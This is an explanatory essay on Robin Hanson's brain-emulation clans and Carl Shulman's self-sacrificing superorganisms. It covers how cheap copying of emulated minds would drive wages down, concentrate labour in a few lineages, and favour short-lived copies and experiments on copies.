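# Brain-emulation clans and superorganisms as early models of coordinated AI copies

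## Brain emulations, copies and the people who analysed them

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the behaviour of one particular human brain. Nobody has built one. Economists and philosophers became interested in the idea largely because computers can copy software, so anyone with one emulated engineer could run a thousand, given enough machines. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, pictured an economy in which a few heavily copied people supply most of the labour. Carl Shulman, a philosophy graduate who had worked at a hedge fund and was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked what would happen if copies were willing to give up their own existence for a shared purpose. Hanson's clan and Shulman's superorganism are both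 early models of how many copies of one mind might act together.

### What an emulation is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how someone might make a brain emulation, or upload. Researchers first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as signals reach it. They then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and rebuild the whole as a computer model. If the models of the units are good enough, the assembled brain responds to inputs much as the original person would, even though nobody involved understands how it produces a thought. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

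Neuroscientists distinguish emulations from simulations. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if its outputs match the brain's, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

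Neither Hanson's argument nor Shulman's depends on whether an emulation would feel anything. Hanson pointed out that an emulation would at least act as if it had feelings. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, set the question aside because functional similarity is enough for an emulation to take over a human's job.

### What copying does

To copy an emulation, an operator reads its complete state and writes it to a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds start with the same memories, skills, friends and unfinished thoughts, but they diverge almost at once because they receive different inputs. If one goes to a meeting while the other reads contracts, by evening their memories of the day differ. After some years they may also differ in skills, opinions and loyalties. Later sections call the change in aims and loyalties value drift.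 Hanson expected copies in a very large family to try to be different from one another, as he thought twins did. He held that identical twins who live together differ more than those reared apart.

If people copied themselves at many different times, their copies would be related to varying degrees. A copy made last night shares all but a day of its original's experience, while two copies that separated ten years ago each have ten years of experience that the other does not share. Hanson noted that societies would need laws and customs to determine, among other things, which copies to punish for a crime that one of them committed.

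The operator can also store the state and start fresh copies from it at any later date, each with no memory of anything that happened after the save. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimated that emulations could afford to save a state at least every five minutes of their own experience. Saved states are important to Shulman's argument because they let the operator crudely remedy drift by deleting a copy that has changed and starting another from the old snapshot.

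### The shared assumptions

Hanson and Shulman start from similar conditions, though they hold some more firmly than others. The one that most shapes the scenario is that emulation arrives before anyone can write human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. Hanson's reason in 1994 was that computers might match the brain's raw power long before programmers understood intelligence well enough to write it, and scanning a brain would not require that understanding. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations appear, which leaves a substantial period in which employers want emulated labour.

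Shulman's paper likewise deals only with emulations, but he doubted that the emulation era would last long. In November 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, were debating the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Shulman joined in and asked whether a million John von Neumanns, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human, would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. If they would succeed, the era of clans and superorganisms would be short in calendar time. So far, AI has advanced ahead of emulation, contrary to the assumed order. Language models now do skilled programming and research work, while nobody has emulated even a fly.

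Both authors also assume that copying is cheap. A new copy needs a machine to run on but no childhood or schooling, and it can start work the day it is made. Hanson inferred that the population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware, provided somebody paid. Both men conclude from this that wages would fall steeply.

Employers could also pay for faster emulations. Hanson estimated in 2016 that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An employer could then spend the same hardware budget on a thousand workers at human speed or on one worker at a thousand times human speed, who would experience nearly three years in one calendar day.

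In Hanson's scenario, buyers could not get a redesigned mind. Brains are complicated and poorly understood, so he allows only a limited set of useful tweaks. Shulman agreed that most attempts to imitate in software the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. But he expected more from the exceptions than Hanson did, because an experimenter could try a change on thousands of copies, keep the few that improved and delete the rest.

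Yudkowsky thought this assumption was unstable. Hanson had predicted that engineers would cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude while checking that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could do this without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI, and that any technology capable of it could also upgrade the emulations. Hanson replied that the savings were relative to a first emulation, which would probably copy far more detail than it needed. That is a fair answer if the savings come from leaving out irrelevant biochemistry. But if they depend on knowing what the circuits do, Yudkowsky's objection holds, and the emulations would not stay recognisably human for long.

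### Clan and superorganism

In *The Age of Em*, a clan is the set of all emulations copied from the same original human. An emulation that began as a scan of John's brain belongs to John's clan even if it dislikes every other member. Hanson expects clan members to trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, but the definition does not depend on that forecast being correct.

Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for aims that the whole group shares. By sacrifice he usually means deletion, often to free hardware for another member. He contrasts these emulations with what he calls self-concerned emulations, which would rather escape. Shulman says the reason for the willingness is not essential. A member might believe that it lives on in its surviving copies and so loses little, or it might believe that deletion is the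 end of it and accept that anyway, as a soldier might for a country.

A clan whose members constantly quarrel over money is therefore still a clan, but not a superorganism. A superorganism also doesn't have to include a whole clan. Suppose one member of a clan of a million joins a religious order. An operator saves her state that week and starts ten thousand copies from it, all willing to be deleted for the order's sake. Those ten thousand are a superorganism, though the rest of the clan may want nothing to do with them.

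Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. Each would finish one task and then end or retire, and he expects emulations to see such an ending as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death. A clan that thinks this way already meets much of Shulman's condition for a superorganism. But Hanson's copies treat ending as an ordinary part of working life, whereas Shulman's accept it for the sake of the group's shared aims. A good argument for clans, or even for short-lived copies, is therefore not enough to make the case for superorganisms.

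Shulman borrowed the word "superorganism" from biology. According to Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, William Morton Wheeler proposed more than a century ago that a colony of social insects is a superorganism when it has physically distinct castes for reproduction and for nursing. Wheeler compared such a colony to an animal's body, in which the germ line produces eggs and sperm while the other cells, the soma, keep the body going and die with it. A worker ant is roughly like a skin cell, and its genes reach the next generation mostly through the relatives it serves. Kovaka writes in *A Defense of Superorganisms* that the idea that some insect colonies are functional wholes on which natural selection acts is widely accepted, but the further claim that they resemble organisms in important ways is controversial.

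Shulman uses "superorganism" more loosely than Wheeler. His version requires no castes, since any member could in principle supply the saved state for the next batch of copies. It relies on members' willingness to be deleted, where an ant colony relies on anatomy. That creates a risk, because an emulated human, unlike an ant, could reconsider the arrangement.

### The works and their evidence

In a 1994 essay in the magazine Extropy, Hanson already suggested that some families of copies might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. His disagreement with Shulman began fourteen years later, in the debate on Overcoming Bias. On 22 November 2008 Hanson posted *Emulations Go Foom*, in which he argued that the leading emulation project could hardly be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. Shulman answered in the comments that copies of one carefully chosen person would form cartels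 of unprecedented cohesion and size. Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Shulman published a longer post the same day and another on 23 November, about whether emulations would submit to replacement, and Hanson replied on the 24th. During this exchange Hanson suggested the short name "ems", which Yudkowsky accepted and Hanson later used in the title of his book.

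Shulman presented the superorganism argument in a seminar at the Oxford Martin School on 27 January 2010. The seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), covered intelligent software in general and compared groups of self-sacrificing programs to social insects and multicellular life. His paper from the same year has seven pages of text and covers only emulations. Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain and that contracts would secure most of the same gains. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* was published on 1 June 2016, and a revised paperback with four new sections and 18% more text came out on 5 June 2018.

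None of these works reports an experiment on emulations, because no emulations existed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies standard results from economics and other sciences, choosing whichever values seem most likely or simplest. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Shulman, who called his paper a "very brief sketch", argues from selection that if one kind of lineage gets more output from the same hardware, competition will make that kind more common.

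Arguments like these are strongest when the conclusion follows directly from cheap copying, because the software industry offers a reasonable precedent. They are much weaker on how a person would behave towards a million duplicates. On that question, Hanson and Shulman rely on analogies (twins, soldiers, political factions, poor societies of the past) that do not all support the same conclusion. In 2008 Hanson complained that people trusted their own social intuitions over the findings of professional social scientists. Shulman replied that he knew the findings perfectly well, but nobody had an observation that could settle the matter.

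### Where brain emulation stands

The 2008 technical roadmap that Shulman relied on, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, suggested that human emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century. Work is still at the scale of worms, insects and very young fish. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans* and several adult fruit flies, along with scans of larval zebrafish brains that still need human correction. Models built on the worm's wiring reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain fly models reproduce some known circuit activity. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a further map, of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, put the count at over 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists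 soon had versions of the map playing video games, and the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) insisted in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got highly realistic walking that was biologically meaningless. Emulating a human brain is much further off. Tracing a neuron in recent zebrafish projects costs about $100, so tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain at that price would cost more than eight trillion dollars. Computing clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but only with simplified neurons. No method yet records every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once,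 and researchers do not know which biological details a faithful emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

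## How cheap copying fills a labour market with a few lineages

Hanson's 1994 economic case for clans begins with wages, using the example of an imaginary emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her paintings, spouse and job, so the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend mostly on what it could earn.

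If contract lawyers earn well above the least an emulated lawyer would live on, a lender can advance the price of a brain and body for her copy and take repayment out of the copy's wages, so the copy needs no savings. The lawyer sets the lowest expected income at which she would make a copy, taking into account whatever else matters to her, such as the company of copies or the extra competition for work. As long as the market pays more than that, she keeps making copies, and each copy can do the same.

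### Why a few willing people are enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that firms employ 10,000 contract lawyers at $100,000 a year. Each copy of Ruth, an emulated lawyer, costs $12,000 a year to run, including hardware, energy and loan repayments. Ruth would rather not have a copy exist unless it also gets $8,000 a year for leisure and comforts, so the lowest wage she accepts is $20,000. At the current wage, each copy earns $80,000 more than that, so lenders readily fund more copies. The wage falls as the copies multiply. If firms would hire 20,000 lawyers at $50,000 and 50,000 at $20,000, Ruth keeps copying herself until about 50,000 lawyers work for $20,000 each. Nearly all of them are Ruth's copies, and lawyers who hold out for $60,000 have no jobs. Firms get five times as much legal work for the same total of $1 billion a year.

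In an ordinary labour market, workers who refuse low pay keep wages up. If 9,999 of 10,000 lawyers refuse to work for less than $60,000, the remaining one can do only one lawyer's work, so firms have to pay the others what they ask. Copying removes that limit, so the least demanding capable person sets the terms for the whole occupation, even if most people find the idea of copying themselves repellent.

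Hanson wanted a few such people rather than one, explaining in a footnote that there must be enough of them that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. Suppose the least demanding lawyer after Ruth, Tom, starts copying himself at $25,000. Competition between the two lineages (a lineage is an emulation and the copies descended from it) lowers the wage to $25,000. Below that, Tom drops out, and the wage falls further only if Ruth's copies undercut one another.

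Hanson extended the argument to jobs that no emulation has been trained for. If the wage covers an emulation's minimum plus the cost of learning the job, and someone will lend the money, copies will be made that intend to learn it. Scarce talent also stops earning high pay. In a review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's reasoning that the most skilled workers become as plentiful as any others once anyone can copy them. Employers who now hire fewer lawyers because of the expense would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

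### Bidding for the same machines

Shulman accepted this account and added the hardware market to it. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than the rent on a machine, people want more machines to run copies on. They bid up rents while wages fall, until the two are equal and emulations earn a subsistence wage. With competition that intense, he argued, even a modest productivity advantage would let a new lineage outbid the others for hardware.

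Suppose that an emulation does work worth $12,000 a year, all of which goes to renting the machine it runs on. A lineage that gets 10% more work out of the same machine earns $13,200. It can offer $12,600 for the machine and put the remaining $600 towards another copy, while the present occupant cannot bid more than $12,000. As the better lineage spreads, its extra output also lowers the price of the work, and the occupant soon cannot afford even the old rent. The 10% is an illustration, since Shulman gave no figure, but he expected the advantage to come largely from the freedom to copy and delete workers.

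A human who is 10% less productive than a colleague can usually accept somewhat lower pay and keep working. An emulation earning a subsistence wage cannot accept less, so a small difference in output can decide whether a lineage exists. This argument requires wages to be very close to subsistence. Ruth, earning $20,000, could absorb a 10% disadvantage by giving up a quarter of her comforts.

### Which attitudes spread

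Hanson thought wages could stop falling for two reasons. Capable emulations might all decide that a copy wasn't worth making at the going wage, which is what stops Ruth at $20,000. Or emulations might reach the point where living on less would make them too unproductive to earn the income they needed. He granted that people's present values would stop the fall early, since few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for subsistence wages, but he did not expect those values to last.

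Ordinary populations change their values slowly. Hanson's example of a minority that might eventually dominate was the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. Emulations can multiply far faster, and each copy starts with its parent's values. If somebody as able as Ruth wants only $3,000 in comforts, that person's copies can work for $15,000 and displace hers. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay. Employers would compare the price of a finished piece of work, so a lineage can also win by working faster or concentrating better, even if it costs more per hour.

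Hanson therefore expected selection to favour people who value life even when it is hard. He expected it to remove only the "frills" that contribute nothing to long-term output, so he did not expect workers to become as poor as possible. A holiday that keeps a worker productive, for example, makes up for the working time it takes.

Competition similarly selects against copying too little or too much. A lineage that is reluctant to copy itself passes up profitable work and ends with a smaller share of wealth and population. One that copies for pleasure does well for a while. Suppose it keeps making copies after the market is full, when each new one costs $12,000 a year to run and earns $11,000. A thousand of these lose $1 million a year. The lineage outnumbers its rivals until its savings run out, and then thriftier lineages buy the machines. Over many rounds of copying, the lineages that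 invest in copies, training or rest according to what each returns win out.

The same reasoning favours lineages whose members accept a high risk of failure. Suppose that a venture needs one copy for a year, at $12,000, and has one chance in ten of making $200,000. Otherwise, the copy runs out of money and loses its brain and body. A lineage that tries a hundred independent ventures spends $1.2 million and can expect about $2 million back. A lineage whose members dread eviction refuses all such ventures and falls behind.

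In another footnote, Hanson proposed that emulations would come to value the returns of each short period roughly logarithmically. When a lineage reinvests its wealth, each period's return multiplies that wealth, and logarithms turn the multiplications into sums. A bet that triples the stake or destroys nine-tenths of it, with equal odds, has an average return of 55%. But a lineage that stakes everything on it twice, winning once and losing once, has 30% of its money left. Selection of this kind would produce people who are relaxed about losing a copy but careful with the lineage's whole fortune, so Hanson did not conclude that selection rewards gambling in general.

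Caplan thought Hanson had not taken selection far enough. In a second review on Econlib, he asked why emulations would not be mostly copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. If they were, the wage argument would be stronger, because such people would accept almost any terms, but it would be harder to predict emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary people, as Hanson does throughout *The Age of Em*. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, thought less selection would be needed. Employers would only have to find people willing to be copied knowing that the copies would earn little. If a large fraction of capable people are willing, employers have little need to select for docility as well.

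### The figures in The Age of Em

By 2016 Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware rental and supporting utilities once 1,000 humans had been scanned into emulations that compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds were available. He expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

Cheap copying and competition imply that wages fall, but not by how much. The repeated thousands look like round numbers that Hanson chose for simplicity. A factor of four is also very loose, since with running costs of $12,000 it would allow any wage up to $48,000, more than double Ruth's floor. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether Hanson meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, and an unsigned reply, apparently from Hanson, guessed that 10% was typical. For Ruth, that would be a wage of $13,200.

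A commenter on Overcoming Bias recalled another figure from the book, wages of about double the hardware cost, and argued that competition would push wages down to that cost. Even at double the hardware cost, an emulation might have very little left over, because Hanson also estimates that energy and cooling cost about as much as renting the hardware.

Hanson gave a more exact account of the wage in io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* For a given type of job, it has three parts:

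*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share the training, and *c* is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. If training costs $10 million, each copy has to recover $100,000 over its career in a lineage of 100 copies, but only $1,000 in a lineage of 10,000. Sharing the training cost gives large lineages an advantage over small ones even if their members are no better at the work, and the advantage is greatest in jobs that take long or expensive training.

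In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, Hanson expects subsistence and median wages to keep falling as computing gets cheaper. He also expects the top few clans to take a slowly growing share of jobs and capital, partly because employers learn which clans are best at which work.

### How many clans

If employers can have as many copies of the best worker as they like, they have little reason to hire the second best. Hanson calculated the gap between the two in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback, posted on Overcoming Bias. Among 10 billion people whose ability at some task follows a normal distribution, the best will on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.147 of a standard deviation ahead of the second best. Using the spread of wages in today's economy to convert ability into output, he estimated that the best worker would be four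 to five times as productive as the median person, a little over 3% more productive than the second best and 5% more productive than the third.

These figures are consistent. If 6.4 standard deviations multiply output by about 4.5, then 0.147 standard deviations multiply it by about 1.035. Unlike the figure of thousands, they come from a calculation, which assumes that today's wages measure productivity well and that ability follows a normal curve even at the extreme. Hanson thought the true gaps were probably larger, because real distributions tend to have thicker tails and many of the best people would be the wrong age to scan.

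A 3% lead is smaller than the 10% in the example above, but it would still be enough to win the competition for machines where wages are at subsistence. The lead is only at one task, though, and the best contract lawyer is unlikely to also be the best plumber. The number of surviving clans therefore depends on how many distinct jobs the economy has and how far talent carries over between them, neither of which Hanson derives.

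Hanson estimated how concentrated emulation clans would be by analogy with consumer brands. In *The Future of Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, he cited a study of market shares for 506 brands of food and 665 of sporting goods. In most product categories a few big brands held most of the market, though none had more than 75%. He expected a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way, and most emulations to come from "a few hundred well-known clans", with probably no clan above a third of the total. He also expected concentration because people might prefer to deal with types of person they had come to know well over a lifetime.

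Hanson's estimate of the number of lineages has changed between works. In 1994 he suggested that copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every job, if scanning a new brain was very expensive or if hardware was already cheap enough to run the first emulations very fast. He later put the number at a few hundred clans, and in the book at 1,000. He also lists a much larger number of viable clans among the variations on his main scenario. The comparison with brands makes heavy concentration plausible, but it cannot settle whether there would be 50 clans or 5,000. It is also imperfect because members of a clan, unlike branded products, might decide to set up on their own.

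### Why a lineage might limit its own copying

Ruth's copies do badly if each decides for itself whether to make more. They compete the wage down to their floor of $20,000 and gain nothing from being able to work for less than Tom. If they all held out for just under $25,000, Tom would stay out of the market, and on the same demand figures about 40,000 of them would have work. Together they would earn nearly $200 million a year above their floor.

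Hanson compared a trained emulation to software, which sells for far more than the cost of one more copy because the developer has to recover the cost of writing it. An emulation that has paid for years of training likewise has to recover that cost. In 1994 he suggested that some families of copies would formally centralise decisions about copying, so that members could no longer copy themselves at will, and that others might manage with informal arrangements.

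He gave more detail in the discussion on Overcoming Bias. The clan pays for a member's training and marketing, and by contract takes a fraction of its wages in return. The member may make a copy to fill a job opening, but the copy has to pay the clan's share, so it cannot accept a subsistence wage. Clans that fail to enforce such terms do not recover their costs and disappear.

Clans could also gain by coordinating with each other. Hanson calculated that if the two best clans at a job agreed on wages and competed only with the third, members of the best clan could take about 30 extra minutes of leisure in a ten-hour working day, and members of the second about 10. Without such a deal, the best clan's members would get 20 extra minutes and the second's would get none.

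Shulman saw the same problem in the market for improved emulations. If a developer spends heavily to find a better way to train a mind, and the improved emulation then copies itself as much as it can, wages drop to subsistence and the developer captures little of the value. Patents and copyrights might help, but labour would be such a large part of every firm's costs that firms would be more tempted to pirate a good worker than anyone is to pirate software today. Shulman's solution was a superorganism, whose members share stable aims and can therefore refrain from excess copying without a court to stop them, and use the profit for further experiments.

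The commenter who expected wages to equal hardware cost also thought Hanson's contracts would fail, because an emulation facing deletion when its clan won't let it work cheaply has nothing to lose by breaking the agreement. If even one escaped, found an employer and started copying itself, the clan would lose its margin. Hanson answered that the contracts are necessary to cover fixed costs, so only clans that have them will survive. That explains why such contracts would spread if clans could enforce them, but not how clans would enforce them against a worker with nothing to lose.

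Hanson had a partial answer from 1994, when he suggested that lenders might refuse anyone whose copy-relative had deliberately defaulted. If lenders treated breaches of a clan's wage agreement the same way, a defector would find it hard to pay for machines, and its relatives would have a reason to report it. Shulman's version avoids the problem of defection as long as every member keeps the shared aims, but it offers less protection against outsiders. A stolen copy might refuse out of loyalty to work for the thief, but Hanson feared that pirates would torture stolen copies into working.

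Self-restraint would not necessarily make the workers better off either. Another commenter pointed out that if part of the wage belongs to the clan, whoever controls the clan decides how to spend it. Hanson thought members this similar had the best chance of controlling their organisation, but he agreed that it was not obvious where the surplus would go.

### Where the model could fail

In the passage that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson states two conditions for near-subsistence wages: enough emulations must be willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and they must not have "organized to avoid competing with each other". The first condition is more likely to hold, because the argument needs only a few willing people. The second conflicts with what he says about clans. A clan that can hold its own members to a minimum wage is an organisation for avoiding competition, and only rival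 clans keep it in check. Rivals may hesitate to enter, since a newcomer must spend $10 million on training before it can compete, and its arrival will push down the wage it was relying on to recover that money. That hesitation is presumably why Hanson's wage formula includes an extra payoff for competing. With only a few dozen scanned people, the payoff could stay large for a long time.

Governments could also stop the fall in wages by restricting copies or setting a minimum wage. Hanson conceded in an io9 interview that a minimum wage could raise pay, but he expected employers to evade it by secretly using copies of themselves. The higher the minimum, the more eager they would be to do this, so he thought only draconian enforcement would work. Shulman doubted that a state could enforce such rules without emulated police officers. Both thought that a country with strict rules would fall behind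 countries without them. But Hanson told io9 that he assumes low regulation partly because it is easier to analyse, and that reason is not evidence that governments would choose not to intervene.

Caplan objected on Econlib that even the friendliest countries have many regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten people in power, and that land and natural resources would also cause delays. These delays would slow the growth in copies and give human workers more time. They would help the emulations less, because if zoning rules kept machines scarce, copies would bid against one another for them and the higher prices would go to the hardware's owners.

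In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant proposed treating each lineage as a single citizen, whatever its size. Each lineage would get a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and would have to support its own copies, so those that copied sparingly could stay rich. Another replied that most of the population would still belong to lineages that had chosen to have many poor members, unless such lineages were rare, and that less efficient lineages would need protection from more efficient ones. So the proposal could preserve wealthy lineages without making the typical emulation better off.

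A reader of Caplan's review asked what the emulations would produce and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means things like computers, energy and cooling. Those needs can sustain a growing population if factories can keep expanding, but this leaves open how much demand there would be for other work, such as contract law. In 1994 Hanson had acknowledged that the labour market would need time to absorb new workers, because people learn most jobs by watching colleagues, and the first emulations would have mostly human colleagues working at human speed.

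Employers in some trades might prefer near-identical workers. A client who was satisfied with one copy of Ruth knows roughly what to expect from the next, and Hanson thought this would help large families of copies build a reputation. But he also noted that their lack of diversity might be a disadvantage where creativity matters. If fifty copies of Ruth look for loopholes in the same contract, they will probably find many of the same ones. A firm might then get more from one copy of Tom than from the fiftieth Ruth, even if Tom is 10% worse at the job, and Ruth's lineage could not simply outbid his for the machine. The argument that a few lineages would dominate is therefore strongest for occupations with many separate, standard tasks, such as drafting ordinary contracts.

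Hanson partly allows for this in *The Age of Em*, where he expects work teams to combine different thinking styles. He also expects innovation to matter less to emulations than to humans, because their economy would grow mainly by adding machines and workers. If he is wrong about innovation, research could support far more clans than contract law would.

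## Short-lived copies: what they add to output and why one might accept deletion

When wages are at subsistence, a lineage with a 10% advantage can take its rivals' machines. Shulman thought emulations willing to accept deletion could multiply their output several times. He started from the fact that people work unevenly, since they get tired, distracted and bored, and do no work while asleep.

### Working only at one's best

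In Shulman's procedure, an operator saves an emulation's state at regular intervals and identifies the most productive one. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the task is done, and uses the same machine to run a fresh copy for the next task. Every copy starts alert and finishes before it tires. Copies also don't get bored with repetitive work, because each one runs only briefly and has no memory of the tasks other copies have done.

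Suppose that Ruth, the emulated contract lawyer, works 10 hours out of every 24, at an average of 60% of her best rate. Each day she does as much as she could in six hours at her best. Copies started from her best state and run one after another on the same machine would do 24 hours' worth, or four times as much. Most of the gain comes from filling the 14 hours when she isn't working, which multiplies output by 2.4. Replacing her average work with her best multiplies it again by about 1.7.

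In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. The surgeon sleeps for one night and is saved in that rested state. A copy then operates until it begins to tire and finishes its current operation. Another copy of the rested surgeon takes over, so nobody has to sleep after the first night.

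Alexander applies the same trick to holidays, imagining an emulation that is on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. All the copies remember a life of constant leisure, yet 99.9% of the company's emulations are at work at any moment. Shifts of 24 hours would exhaust them, so an employer would probably do better with shorter ones.

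Employers could not save as much money by speeding up an emulation's rest. Alexander mentions that an emulation could take a week's holiday at a thousand times its normal speed and be back at work in about ten minutes. But running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a week of experience costs about the same however quickly it passes. With copying, the employer pays for one holiday or one night's sleep and spreads the cost over as many copies as it likes.

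### How large the gain is

Shulman wrote that the procedure might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour. Hanson puts the saving from short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", at "a factor of two or three". His spurs start work at the beginning of the day and end or retire by its close, and he expects many of their tasks to take about an hour.

The figure of an hour comes from research on fatigue. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson says mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. Workers therefore need to spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks, and should not go much more than an hour or two without one.

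These numbers allow a rough check on his estimate. Hanson expects an ordinary emulation to work perhaps 12 hours a day, or 10.8 after breaks. One-hour copies run back to back would work all 24. Both kinds of worker slow down by about 6% over an hour, so fatigue makes little difference to the comparison. The gain is 24 divided by 10.8, or about 2.2, which is within Hanson's range and comes almost entirely from cutting out sleep, leisure and breaks.

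For Ruth's gain to be fourfold rather than 2.2-fold, her best state would have to be about 1.8 times as productive as her ordinary rested state. Shulman thought the gap between peak and average could be very large, and cited research on sleep loss, rest breaks in computer work and medical errors on long shifts. This research is good evidence that tired people work badly, but little evidence of how much better a rested person's best hour is than an ordinary hour. Hanson's estimate is therefore safer, though "severalfold" is vague enough that the two men may not disagree.

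Both estimates leave out the time a copy spends learning its task. If each one-hour copy of Ruth spends ten minutes reading instructions and five writing up her results, the fourfold gain falls to threefold. For longer jobs, Shulman suggested taking a new snapshot after the emulation has learned what the job requires. Suppose a merger file takes six hours to read and the contract has twenty sections, each of which takes an hour to draft. If twenty copies each read the file, the job takes 140 hours of machine time. If one Ruth reads it, rests and is then copied twenty times, the job takes 26 hours plus her resting time. Somebody still has to check that the sections fit together, so the method suits work that divides into largely independent parts.

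Even a twofold gain in output per machine would matter greatly in the market for machines, because a lineage whose members insist on living through their own evenings and nights would need two machines to do the work a rival does with one.

### What the copy does not learn

Hanson says the drawback of short-lived copies is that they miss the chance to learn from their tasks. In the comments on Caplan's Econlib critique of The Age of Em, a reader asked why anyone would leave an emulation running after it had done its job, when an employer could switch on a chef, ask for a recipe and switch the chef off again. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

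How much an employer loses by deleting a copy depends on what there is to learn in the job. Suppose one Ruth keeps working for years and the operator takes a new snapshot of her every month. The short-lived copies then start with as much general experience of contract law as an ordinary lawyer of her age, but they lack knowledge of particular clients and cases. One copy might spend an hour negotiating with a client and discover that he always gives way on payment dates but never on liability. She can leave a note for the next copy, but it won't convey everything she noticed about how he bargains. Short-lived copies therefore suit work where cases are much alike better than work that depends on long acquaintance.

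Forgoing experience also has an advantage in Hanson's account, because he expects minds to become less flexible as they accumulate it. After a few subjective centuries, he expects, an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. Deleting a copy after an hour's work adds nothing to the age of the saved state, so an employer can keep using copies of a lawyer at her peak for as long as the job stays the same. Shulman saw a further advantage, since a fresh copy also has its original's loyalties.

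Sometimes an employer would want the worker to forget. Hanson suggests using short-lived copies to protect privacy in counselling and auditing, and describes a sealed computer, or "safe", that can send out only one bit of information. Suppose Ruth knows a secret that would persuade Tom to sign a contract, but she can't reveal it. Each of them puts a copy in the safe. Ruth's copy tells Tom's copy everything, Tom's copy answers yes or no, and the operator deletes both copies. Tom learns that he would agree if he knew what Ruth knows, but he doesn't learn the secret. A human lawyer can't offer this, because people can't reliably forget a secret they have heard.

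### Experiments on copies

Shulman thought that experimenting on copies could be more important than peak-state copying, because it could improve the worker repeatedly rather than multiply output once. An experimenter would teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best performers, and delete the rest.

Copies make unusually good experimental subjects. Researchers comparing two ways of teaching human pupils have to allow for differences between the pupils. If an experimenter gives 100 copies of Ruth one course and 100 copies another, all 200 start out identical, so any sizeable difference in their results probably comes from the courses. Hanson noticed this in 1994, but he was thinking of experiments to change people's values with crude equivalents of drugs or even torture. He said he did not advocate such experiments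 and suspected they would be unnecessary, because human values were already varied and flexible enough.

If each round of training made the worker 2% more productive, she would produce twice as much after 35 rounds and four times as much after 70, which equals the whole gain from peak-state copying in Ruth's case. The 2% is invented, and later rounds would yield less because an experimenter would presumably find the easiest improvements first. But each improvement stays in the saved state and passes to every later copy.

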